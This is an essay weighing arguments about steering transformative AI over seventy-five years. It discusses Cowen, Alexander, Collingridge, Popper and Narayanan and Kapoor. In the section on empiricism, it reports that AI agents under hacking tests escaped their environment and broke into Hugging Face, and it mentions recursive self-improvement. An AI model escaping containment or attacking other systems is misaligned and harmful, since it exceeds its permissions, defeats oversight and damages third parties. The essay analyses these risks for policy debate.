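# Steering transformative AI toward long-run human flourishing when its effects cannot be foreseen

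## What it means to steer AI over seventy-five years

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, officials and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can influence how it will have changed the world by 2101, seventy-five years after 2026. Many of today's children will still be alive in 2101, after most of the people now making decisions about AI have died.

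The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term, and Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by AI's consequences, regardless of whether a machine has feelings or thinks as people do. A system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the price of human labour, the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. A technology useful only for surveillance would also qualify if it changed society enough. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all intellectual work, is a narrower idea. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. It is certainly easy to set the bar too low. The Industrial Revolution changed how most people worked, where they lived and how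 many people there were, and it is hard to argue that the internet has changed as much.

Flourishing means that lives and societies go well. People disagree about whether that requires happiness, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship that may matter even when they bring no pleasure. In *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that writers since Plato have described ideal societies, many of which now look dystopian. A planner who aimed for a single picture of 2101 could therefore achieve it without people flourishing.

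Steering means acting now to make better long-run outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone can describe those outcomes in advance. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed asking which actions today fit people's long-term interests instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. They count the West's containment of the Soviet Union as a success of this kind, and they list the sudden, peaceful end of the Cold War among the well-known failures of prediction. If containment worked, it did so even though hardly anyone foresaw how the Cold War would end. Lempert and colleagues allow that luck may have helped. A success picked in hindsight is also weak evidence that steering usually works.

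Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to them. A fire insurer faces a milder uncertainty, because it can use decades of claims to estimate roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Nobody has comparable records for transformative AI. Lempert and colleagues also count disagreement over how to value the outcomes as part of deep uncertainty, which would include disagreement about what flourishing is. They advise decision-makers to look for actions that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, because a policy that fits one best guess can fail if that guess is wrong.

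### Foresight, judgement and correction

People arguing about AI's long-run future often confuse four things: foreseeing which technologies will exist, foreseeing what they will do to society, knowing whether a particular action today will ultimately help or harm, and keeping the ability to correct mistakes. It is possible to have one of these without the others.

An engineer in 1951 who knew the computers of the day could reasonably predict faster and cheaper ones, but would have found it much harder to predict their effects on newspapers, courtship or elections. An official deciding whether to fund a computing laboratory would have needed to predict even more, including the difference that one laboratory would make to everything that came after. Yet a country that foresaw none of this could still keep courts, a free press and a legislature able to change the law once the effects appeared.

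A society can correct a technology's harms without having predicted them, because correction relies on observing present conditions. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without a weather forecast as long as it can measure the current temperature and the boiler still responds. Correcting a technology requires people who notice the harm, people with the power to act on it, and a change that is still practical to make. The harm must also become visible in time and be reversible. Extinction is irreversible, and lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, may be too. Correction also doesn't settle whether an action helps or harms in the long run, since nobody knows what effects the correction itself will have in 2101.

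### The planner of 1951

A planner in 1951, seventy-five years before 2026, is a useful stand-in for a planner today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the main inventions and ideas of 1925 to 2025, and the 1951 planner could have foreseen many of the later ones. Jet aircraft, digital computers and transistors already existed, and physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than a decade. From these she could have extrapolated mass air travel, smaller and cheaper computers, and nuclear power stations. Rockets had already reached space, so satellites would not have startled her.

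Other items on the list gave her nothing to extrapolate from. Biologists did not know the structure of DNA until 1953, so in 1951 there was no trend pointing to DNA fingerprinting or genetically modified crops. To predict social media, she would have had to imagine a string of inventions and then the habits that people formed around them. The contraceptive pill falls in between. Chemists were already working on synthetic hormones, and a well-informed planner might have guessed at the pill, but its effects on marriage, careers and family size would have been much harder to predict.

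Hindsight makes her look better than she should. In 1951 a nuclear-powered aeroplane was as natural an extrapolation as a cheap computer, and the United States was funding research on nuclear-powered flight. Forecasts that people wrote down at the time and others later scored are a more rigorous test.

### Calendar years and years of progress

The next seventy-five years may bring much more than seventy-five years' worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to substitute for human researchers would more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in less than a decade. At ten times that pace, seventy-five years' worth of progress would take seven and a half years. Suppose that progress runs at the tenfold pace for one decade before 2101 and at the old pace for the rest of the period. The world would then see about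 165 years' worth of progress by 2101, which puts someone planning in 2026 in roughly the position of someone in 1861 trying to picture the present.

The argument starts from growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI "workers" can therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. This difference hardly matters while AI does little research, but once AI systems contribute as much as people do, total research effort begins to grow at closer to the AI rate.

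Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a simple growth model and find that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or close to one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. That scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and excludes a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems improve AI. They put the odds of such a feedback loop at roughly even.

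Research requires more than thinking, though. Drug trials take years, and extra thinkers add less and less when laboratories are scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for it. They also reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could account for the decade's progress even if medicine did not advance. The "century" of progress therefore need not resemble the one they list, which includes penicillin and contraceptives. This defends the headline figure but makes it a poor guide to what people would experience.

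MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the trends may also break, with bigger models bringing smaller gains or AI proving only as important as the personal computer. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) do not share many of his views. They tend to expect the steady pace of the last century to continue. He puts more trust in reasoning from causes, which by his count did better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI scaling, but he kept that count informally and wishes he had been stricter. On this evidence the compressed decade is a serious possibility, and a good plan would work whether or not it happens.

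Compressed technological progress is harder to steer because people and their institutions do not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They also offer an equivalent picture in which technology changes at its usual rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Under a tenfold speedup, elections and court cases would keep to their usual schedules, and a society that relies on trial and error would have about a tenth of the time to notice each error.

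### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980) described a version of this difficulty in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this happens because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. For example, a town can decide about cars more easily before it has built suburbs that people can reach only by car.

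Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can still correct and keeping several options open, so that society does not come to depend on any one of them (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For instance, many small units make it easier to change course than a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. His remedy was not better forecasting, but following it does take an easier kind of foresight. Experience with similar decisions can show a planner that a system will be hard to abandon, even when she has no idea what it will do.

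AI could ease the dilemma or make it worse. Faster change would reveal harmful effects sooner, but businesses and governments might also come to depend on AI sooner, and officials would be no quicker to respond. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the speed of change, AI probably makes the dilemma worse overall.

### Late 2026, and four responses

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. Product counts are a weak measure of progress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites more telling evidence. By 20 November, a report had suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development, and OpenAI had published similar, less alarming evidence. A report that California's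 governor commissioned calls for the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system by itself trains a more powerful successor. Hashim and colleagues also quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. This is one person's estimate, but few people in his field would have offered it in 2016, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 per cent.

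People draw four different conclusions from this. Some would go ahead with AI, because nobody can forecast its long-run effects well enough to justify giving up the benefits. Others, including MacAskill, would work to keep the future correctable, so that people who know more than we do can still change course. A third group would slow AI down until its developers and governments understand it better. Christiano thinks some slowing will probably be necessary, and MacAskill also favours it, so the groups overlap. A fourth group doubts that anyone can steer AI, because later events will cancel the effects of whatever people do now or change them unpredictably.

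## The case for going ahead despite not knowing

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should go ahead with AI even though nobody can know where it will lead. He made the case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Most people treat ignorance about a powerful new technology as a reason for caution, so Cowen needs other premises to justify going ahead. He offers several, and some are better than his critics acknowledge.

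### Cowen's argument

Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of the changes printing would bring, and that people at the start of the fossil-fuel era did no better. He thinks everyone can imperfectly foresee the short-term effects of a radical technology but is bad at foreseeing anything later, including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everybody.

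Cowen concludes that every specific long-run scenario for AI is unlikely and that none of them should drive policy. He calls this radical agnosticism. He doesn't deny that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But he regards this as a distant possibility, like every other future people try to imagine, and sees no reason to single it out.

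He also explains why intelligent people come to expect disaster. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story about destruction is easier to tell. The planner of 1951 could have described a nuclear war in an afternoon. But she would have had to foresee millions of decisions by people not yet born to describe how the world would avoid that war and how her grandchildren would make a living from computers. A person who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore tend to become more pessimistic the longer she reasons, whether or not the pessimism is justified.

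Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that keeping things as they are is not an option. Most living Americans have known only a world in which their country was dominant and safe and technology did not change radically. He thinks AI is about to end the technological calm, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the safety. Since upheaval is coming anyway, he would rather ask whether people will get something in return.

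Cowen argues that "we should take the plunge" with AI because he expects it to bring large benefits. He thinks it will make intelligence cheap and widely available, help against other existential risks, and let America, which leads in AI, keep its dominance a little longer. If America waited, it might face a Chinese version of the same technology. Cowen sees no prospect of an international agreement, because governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also doubts the health of any civilisation that would turn away from more intelligence.

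He still wants people to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He compares this work to the improvements engineers make to any technology, and he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, a grant programme in which he makes the final decisions. He also expects AI to do a lot of harm, though considerably less harm than good.

### Dispersed knowledge and long-run growth

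Cowen appeals to his readers' "inner Hayekian" when he tells them to stop arguing themselves into alarm. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose. On this view, people find out what a new technology is good for by trying things, and no office could ever know enough to approve the good uses in advance.

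Hayek's process depends on mistakes being survivable. A firm that misjudges its market loses money, and other firms learn from the loss. If a company built an AI system that nobody could control, the loss would fall on everyone, and there might be no firms left to learn from it. Hayek also didn't oppose all regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted laws that restrict poisonous substances or limit working hours, because people can still make their own plans under them.

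Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) offers a different kind of support. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have long struggled to say when the gains justify the losses. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen argues that the comparison gets easier over several generations, since people in today's richer world are, as a whole, plainly better off than people in the eighteenth century. He concludes that growth is the one thing people can confidently call better over time. A rule of favouring sustained growth can therefore guide a decision even when nobody can foresee its eventual effects.

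The rule is compelling because growth compounds. After seventy-five years, an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year is about twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 1 per cent. Cowen also does not discount people's well-being merely because it lies in the future. Investors routinely discount future money, but at a rate of 7 per cent a year, five cents today would count for as much as about 25 trillion dollars in 500 years. Cowen finds it absurd that, on such reasoning, five cents today could outweigh the existence of a future world.

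AI doesn't fit Cowen's rule neatly, because it might raise growth and also make civilisation less stable. Growth has to be sustainable to count. The passage Wiblin picked out to sum up the book, which Cowen agreed was a key one, is about how to raise growth, make civilisation more stable and deal with environmental problems. If future people matter as much as living ones, and there will be many more of them, as Cowen expects, then an event that prevented them from existing would be far worse than a decade of slow growth. The rule doesn't include a way to weigh growth against stability, so a reader could accept all of *Stubborn Attachments* and still want AI to develop more slowly.

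### Cowen's forecasts since then

Cowen held to his conclusion in 2026. In *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Long Game, he described the smartest AI systems as very Western and called this arguably the biggest soft-power victory in history. His 2023 post had treated continued American leadership as one of AI's promises, and he now seems to think that promise is being fulfilled. In March, in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he opposed having the government slow AI down, because America's enemies would not slow theirs.

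Cowen also makes fairly definite economic forecasts. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May that he expects a difficult adjustment but not mass unemployment. In a talk about life after human-level AI, he said that society would need more than a year or two to absorb the technology, though probably less than the forty years America took to distribute electricity well. He told Sana Labs, an AI company, that AI would raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, from a normal American rate of 2 per cent to 2.5. If that lasted for seventy-five years, the economy of 2101 would be about 44 per cent larger than without AI.

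These forecasts are hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Justin Weinberg, who runs the philosophy site Daily Nous, made a similar complaint about the original post. He pointed out in *Thinking about Life with AI* that Cowen makes a bold prediction himself when he claims that AI will upend most people's lives, as unpredictably as fire or printing did. Cowen could reply that he is forecasting the next decade or two and remains agnostic about 2101. But then his growth forecast is little guide to 2101, and it can't reassure anyone who worries about a catastrophe before then.

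Most recently, in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), an August post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen challenges people who fear AI to buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. Options that pay only in a crash are cheap, so someone who expected disaster could spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on them as insurance and keep the rest of her savings in shares. Hardly any of the people who worry about AI do this, and Cowen suggests they may sense deep down that it "really won't be that bad after all".

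The science writer Tom Chivers had already objected that he expects AI to enrich the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make a winning bet worthless. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios include a period of panic when an investor could cash in. The journalist Matthew Yglesias also replied, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), that the investment advice he gets from people who worry about AI safety is mostly optimistic, and that advice such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia has paid off well.

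Cowen's challenge to trade on their beliefs is a fair test for people who expect a slow, visible collapse, but those who expect a long boom and then a sudden end can consistently refuse the trade. In either case, the trade only measures how sincerely people hold their beliefs, not how dangerous AI is.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the 2023 post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accuses Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, which he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. He thinks people had made the same mistake about timing when they assumed that powerful AI was decades away because nobody knew when it would arrive. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 per cent, so he also thought that humanity would probably survive, but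 he objects to Cowen's reasoning.

The accusation is partly unfair. Alexander quotes Cowen's remark about distant possibilities and then "take the plunge", leaving out the passage in between, where Cowen argues that the stable period is ending and lists what AI could offer. Cowen is comparing AI with the alternatives there, and a person can sensibly choose an option they don't believe is safe if the others are no better. But to make that comparison, Cowen needs some idea of how AI is likely to turn out, and he has just said that nobody has one.

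Alexander then considers whether ignorance alone could justify calm. He suggests that Cowen may be relying on a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Humanity has survived so far, so the base rate of extinction is very low, and people should stay close to it unless they have strong evidence otherwise. In response, Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, and the low base rate of extinction wouldn't comfort them.

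But a base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. If AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since farming began, the rate of extinction is zero. Alexander instead compares AI to a more intelligent species succeeding a less intelligent one. He counts about a dozen such cases among humanity's ancestors and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. People on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk began, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

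Alexander's rival reference class is weaker than he makes it sound. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows why most early human species disappeared. None of them built its successor, either. But he only needs the comparison to show that the choice of reference class requires an argument, and he is right about that. Printing is a good precedent if AI remains a tool that does nothing until someone uses it, but a poor one if AI systems pursue their own ends. Researchers can investigate which description fits existing systems, and the answer will be more useful than a longer list of inventions.

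People still argue from low base rates. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He takes biological warfare and perhaps nuclear war more seriously because people understand those dangers and they already exist. Alexander also uses aliens as a comparison, but in his story astronomers have already seen the ship. Much of their disagreement is about whether today's AI systems count as that kind of evidence.

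Alexander also considers the view that a danger has a probability of zero until someone proves otherwise. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic doctors said there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence was no reason to rule transmission out. This view doesn't fit Cowen well, since he calls extinction a distant possibility, not an impossible one. But Cowen never says how distant, and Alexander asks whether he means 33 per cent, 1 per cent, or the 5 to 10 per cent that Alexander attributes to the median AI researcher. A government would act very differently if the risk were 1 per cent than if it were 33 per cent.

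### Why counting scenarios does not yield probabilities

Alexander sees another argument in Cowen's phrase about distant possibilities. If AI could turn out in, say, a hundred ways, and extinction is one of them, then its chance is about 1 per cent. Alexander objects that the hundred scenarios need not be equally likely or equally specific. If each counted equally, anyone could lower the estimated chance of extinction by adding more scenarios to the list.

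Suppose someone wants to know how likely her house is to burn down this year. She lists one possibility with a fire and ninety-nine without, which differ only in the colour she paints the front door. Counting the possibilities gives a 1 per cent chance of fire. She then splits the fire into ninety-nine possibilities, according to where it starts and what causes it. Counting now gives 50 per cent, although nothing about the house has changed. The figure depends on how finely she divides each outcome. To get a real probability, she would have to weight the possibilities, which requires knowing about the wiring, the stove and how often similar houses catch fire.

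Cowen may have been making a more careful point, that detailed stories about the future are nearly always wrong because each detail is another thing that can turn out false. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know exactly how AI will kill everybody. But many different stories end in extinction, so extinction could be fairly likely even if each route to it is improbable, just as a lottery often has a winner even though any one ticket will almost certainly lose. The same goes for a good outcome. We can't tell how likely either outcome is just from knowing that each route to it is unlikely. We would also need to know how many routes there are and how probable each one is.

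Alexander has the same difficulty. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and illustrates this with a question made of nonsense words. His rule gives a probability of one half if the question is whether AI will cause extinction. But if the possible answers are extinction, lasting dictatorship and a tolerable future, an even split gives extinction only a third. Total ignorance doesn't support 50 per cent any better than it supports 1 per cent. Alexander also demands that anyone who settles on a particular figure, however low, give a reason for it, and this demand is sounder.

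### Agnosticism about the odds

An agnostic probably shouldn't ignore a risk just because no one can measure it yet. Suppose that a person can't decide among three ways of estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Judging by past inventions, she would put it at one in ten thousand. She would put it at 1 per cent based on a cautious reading of expert opinion, and at 33 per cent based on the arguments that persuaded Alexander. If she gives these estimates weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, her overall estimate is about 3.6 per cent, and 3.3 percentage points of that come from the view she trusts least.

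To bring that estimate below one in a thousand, she would have to give Alexander's arguments a weight of less than about one in 330. That takes great confidence that he is wrong, which an agnostic by definition doesn't have. Anyone who calls the risk negligible is therefore no longer agnostic and should be able to explain how she knows.

A weakness of this reasoning is that anyone can push the average up by inventing an alarming theory and asking for a small weight for it, so a person still has to decide which theories deserve any weight. She may also refuse to use numbers when her uncertainty is this deep, but that is no reason to act as though the risk were zero, since people buy smoke alarms without calculating the odds of a fire.

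In practice Cowen accepts some of this, since he pays for alignment research. He and a more worried agnostic could agree that the work deserves funding, but they would disagree about whether the same uncertainty justifies slowing AI down, which would mean giving up far more. The answer depends partly on what delay could achieve and partly on how large a chance of disaster the benefits would justify.

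### The end of stasis, and the distrust of long arguments

Cowen is more convincing when he says that the old stability is not available. A world without advanced AI would still have nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and rival great powers, and AI might help with some of these dangers. An argument for stopping AI therefore has to explain what would happen without it, but people who oppose a new technology can easily make the mistake of comparing it with a safe and unchanging present.

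The end of stasis still leaves people with choices about how fast companies develop AI, which kinds they build and what safeguards governments require. Cowen rules out the slower options by claiming that rival countries will not stop and that no international agreement is possible. These are predictions about politics over the next few years, which people can check against events, but they are also predictions about radical change of the kind that he says nobody can make. If they are wrong, the end of stasis is not a reason to hurry.

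Cowen's distrust of long arguments deserves more respect than it usually gets. He jokes about nine-part arguments built from concepts first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier. If each of nine steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 39 per cent chance. At 70 per cent a step, it falls to 4 per cent. People tend to remember how plausible each step seemed and forget to multiply. A deeper reason for caution is that nobody has any experience of superintelligence. As the philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, people learn what causes what from experience and cannot deduce it from ideas alone.

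But a 39 per cent chance is high when the conclusion is that everyone dies. The multiplication also gives only the chance that this argument is sound, and its conclusion may be true for some other reason. Cowen's case for going ahead depends on several claims too, so a Humean should be as wary of it as of any argument on LessWrong. It requires that stability is ending, that rivals won't stop, that AI's benefits will be large, and that these outweigh whatever harm it does.

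An empiricist also has to change course when the evidence arrives. The economist Joshua Gans had preferred to wait for signs of real harm rather than slow AI because of hypothetical scenarios. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After reading an analysis of the incident by the research groups METR and Redwood, Gans wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the time to act had come much sooner than he had imagined and that there were no good options.

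The same incident worried Kaplan far less. One break-in doesn't show that AI could destroy humanity, and Gans may have overreacted. But his change of mind shows a weakness in the policy of waiting. People who plan to act on evidence need to agree beforehand on what would count, or they will argue over each incident after it happens. They also need to still have a workable response when the evidence arrives, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they often won't.

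### Did past technologies turn out well?

Cowen bases his confidence on the history of printing. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he mentions Europe's wars of religion as well. He thinks anyone who could redo history would still choose the press "in a heartbeat".

The long-run record of new technology is very good. Global life expectancy at birth has risen from roughly thirty years in 1800 to above seventy today, and most people are no longer desperately poor, as they were then. Cowen adds that people who migrate generally choose richer societies. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this record that new technologies usually make the world worse.

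Someone who judged the technologies of the Industrial Revolution after seventy-five years, roughly a human lifetime, would have thought much worse of them than someone judging them today. From the 1780s to about 1840, British output per worker grew much faster than wages. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Wages eventually caught up, but by then many people who had entered the mills as children were dead. In the United States, Eli Whitney's cotton gin of the 1790s made cotton far more profitable, and slavery spread with it across the South until the Civil War, some seventy years later.

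The eventual gains came partly from corrective measures taken along the way. Nineteenth-century Britain limited child labour, built sewers, legalised trade unions and gave more men the vote. Historians disagree about how much each contributed, but they are all part of the record that Cowen cites. That record would be better evidence for going ahead while correcting mistakes than for going ahead alone.

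Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. Nobody knows how likely war was on either occasion. Yet both years would appear in a list of outcomes as years without harm from nuclear weapons, so a run of such years can look safer than it was.

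Even a perfect record of surviving new inventions is only limited evidence that they are safe. Alexander uses a round figure of a hundred major inventions. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. At a risk of 3 per cent each, that chance would have fallen to about 5 per cent, and survival would be really surprising. The record is therefore consistent with a 1 per cent risk per invention, which is far more than most people would knowingly accept from a new machine.

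The record of past inventions is also subject to a selection effect, because only survivors can consult it. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants each make a hundred inventions, every one carrying a 1 per cent risk of extinction. About 370 planets would still have inhabitants, and their historians would find that no invention had ever killed everyone. If the risk had been 5 per cent, only about six planets would have survivors, but their historians would find the same thing. Some philosophers reply that we are more likely to find ourselves alive if the risks were low, so our survival is some evidence that they were, though they disagree about how strong that evidence is.

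Cowen describes a similar effect in the Conversations with Tyler episode, where he complains that happiness surveys understate the value of wealth because they poll only the living. They leave out the people who died because nobody had invented the right medicine. By the same reasoning, a history of dangerous technologies will understate the danger if the worst outcomes leave nobody alive to write it.

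The selection effect is much weaker for disasters that most people survive. No single invention has killed a third of humanity in a few years, and if one had, survivors would have recorded it. This is evidence that inventions rarely cause enormous catastrophes, which supports Cowen's position. The evidence would apply to AI if AI disasters came in all sizes, with many small ones for every large one, but it would apply less well if AI stayed manageable up to some level of ability and then suddenly became unmanageable.

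### Humility about scenarios and confidence in the result

Cowen's argument does support humility about scenarios. Weinberg cites a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about the year 2000 that predicted something like video calls, but also predicted that housewives would clean their waterproof living rooms with a hose. A government that planned for only one detailed AI scenario would probably be preparing for the wrong thing, whether that scenario ended in extinction or abundance. Alexander's 33 per cent and Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth deserve the same caution.

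Being unable to foresee AI's effects gives no reason to expect good ones. Nor can Cowen call catastrophe too speculative to guide policy while relying on American leadership and AI's help against other dangers. Someone who expects things to go well needs evidence about AI in particular: that developers can control their systems, that people will notice serious failures early enough to respond, and that slowing down would make matters worse. Cowen partly addresses slowing down by arguing that rivals won't stop. On control, he relies mostly on earlier technologies having turned out well, but few of those could act without a person operating them.

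## The case for keeping the future correctable

Britain's early factories harmed people for decades, but the harm was visible and Parliament still had time to pass laws against it. Many people who doubt that anyone can foresee AI's long-run effects would settle for making sure future generations can also correct mistakes, without trying to describe what a good world would look like in 2101.

People who want to keep the future correctable disagree about how much planning this requires. Some would tackle problems one at a time and strengthen society's defences in the meantime. MacAskill thinks this is too little if AI compresses a century of change into a decade, and that society needs a general direction even when nobody can describe where it should end up.

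### Small reforms that people can undo

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended working on one problem at a time, a method he called piecemeal engineering. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils people suffer now and tries to reduce them by changing single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. Popper contrasted this approach with that of the utopian engineer, who first designs an ideal society and then rebuilds everything to match.

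Popper thought people agree more easily about what makes them miserable than about what would make life perfect. He also thought nobody knows enough to rebuild a whole society, and that those who try cannot learn from their failures. If a government raises the school leaving age and crime then falls, researchers can investigate whether the reform caused the drop. If it replaces the schools, police, courts and farms in the same year, nobody can tell which change did what. A utopian plan also takes so long that its leaders are tempted to silence the people it hurts along the way, who are best able to report that it isn't working.

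Another of Popper's arguments, from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), applies to forecasts for 2101. A society's future depends partly on what its members will discover, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. The planner of 1951 could not have predicted genetically modified crops because they depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

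In Popper's scheme, voters and officials correct mistakes when people complain of harm they are already suffering, either by changing the institution responsible or by removing the government at an election. Popper valued democracy largely because it lets people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

The physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who came to a similar view. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. He placed his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is a stricter requirement than Popper's, whose method can work despite wrong decisions as long as they are small and somebody notices. Von Neumann had in mind technologies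 that affect the whole earth at once, where a mistake might not be small.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, apply much the same outlook to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to remain a tool that people can control and its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI will matter little.

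Their forecast depends on the gap between inventing an AI method and getting millions of people to work differently because of it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are two years old and come from the beginning of the technology's spread.

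Hospitals have particular reason to adopt AI slowly. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly picking up cases that doctors had already noticed.

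If AI spreads this slowly, the people who use and regulate it have time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most corrections to the companies that deploy AI and the regulators of each industry, who already change products or rules in response to accidents, audits and inspections. They point to self-driving cars, which Cruise deployed aggressively, with worse safety results than the more cautious Waymo. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and by 2025 it was about to shut down.

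Correction only works when somebody can trace the harm. This is easier with a car crash, which happens at a known time and place and involves a car with a known manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies adapt to whatever regulators measure. If a rule applies only to high-risk AI, a company may split or relabel its product to escape the rule, and the harm may continue unmonitored. Paz proposes that officials treat each rule as a hypothesis to test and revise, but they can't revise a rule sensibly if their records no longer show harm that is still happening.

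Because surprises will still happen, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning acting now to improve society's ability to deal with them. In phishing, for example, a fraudster tricks an employee into revealing a password. An AI model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse won't stop the fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training will stop much of it, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to limit the damage from an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

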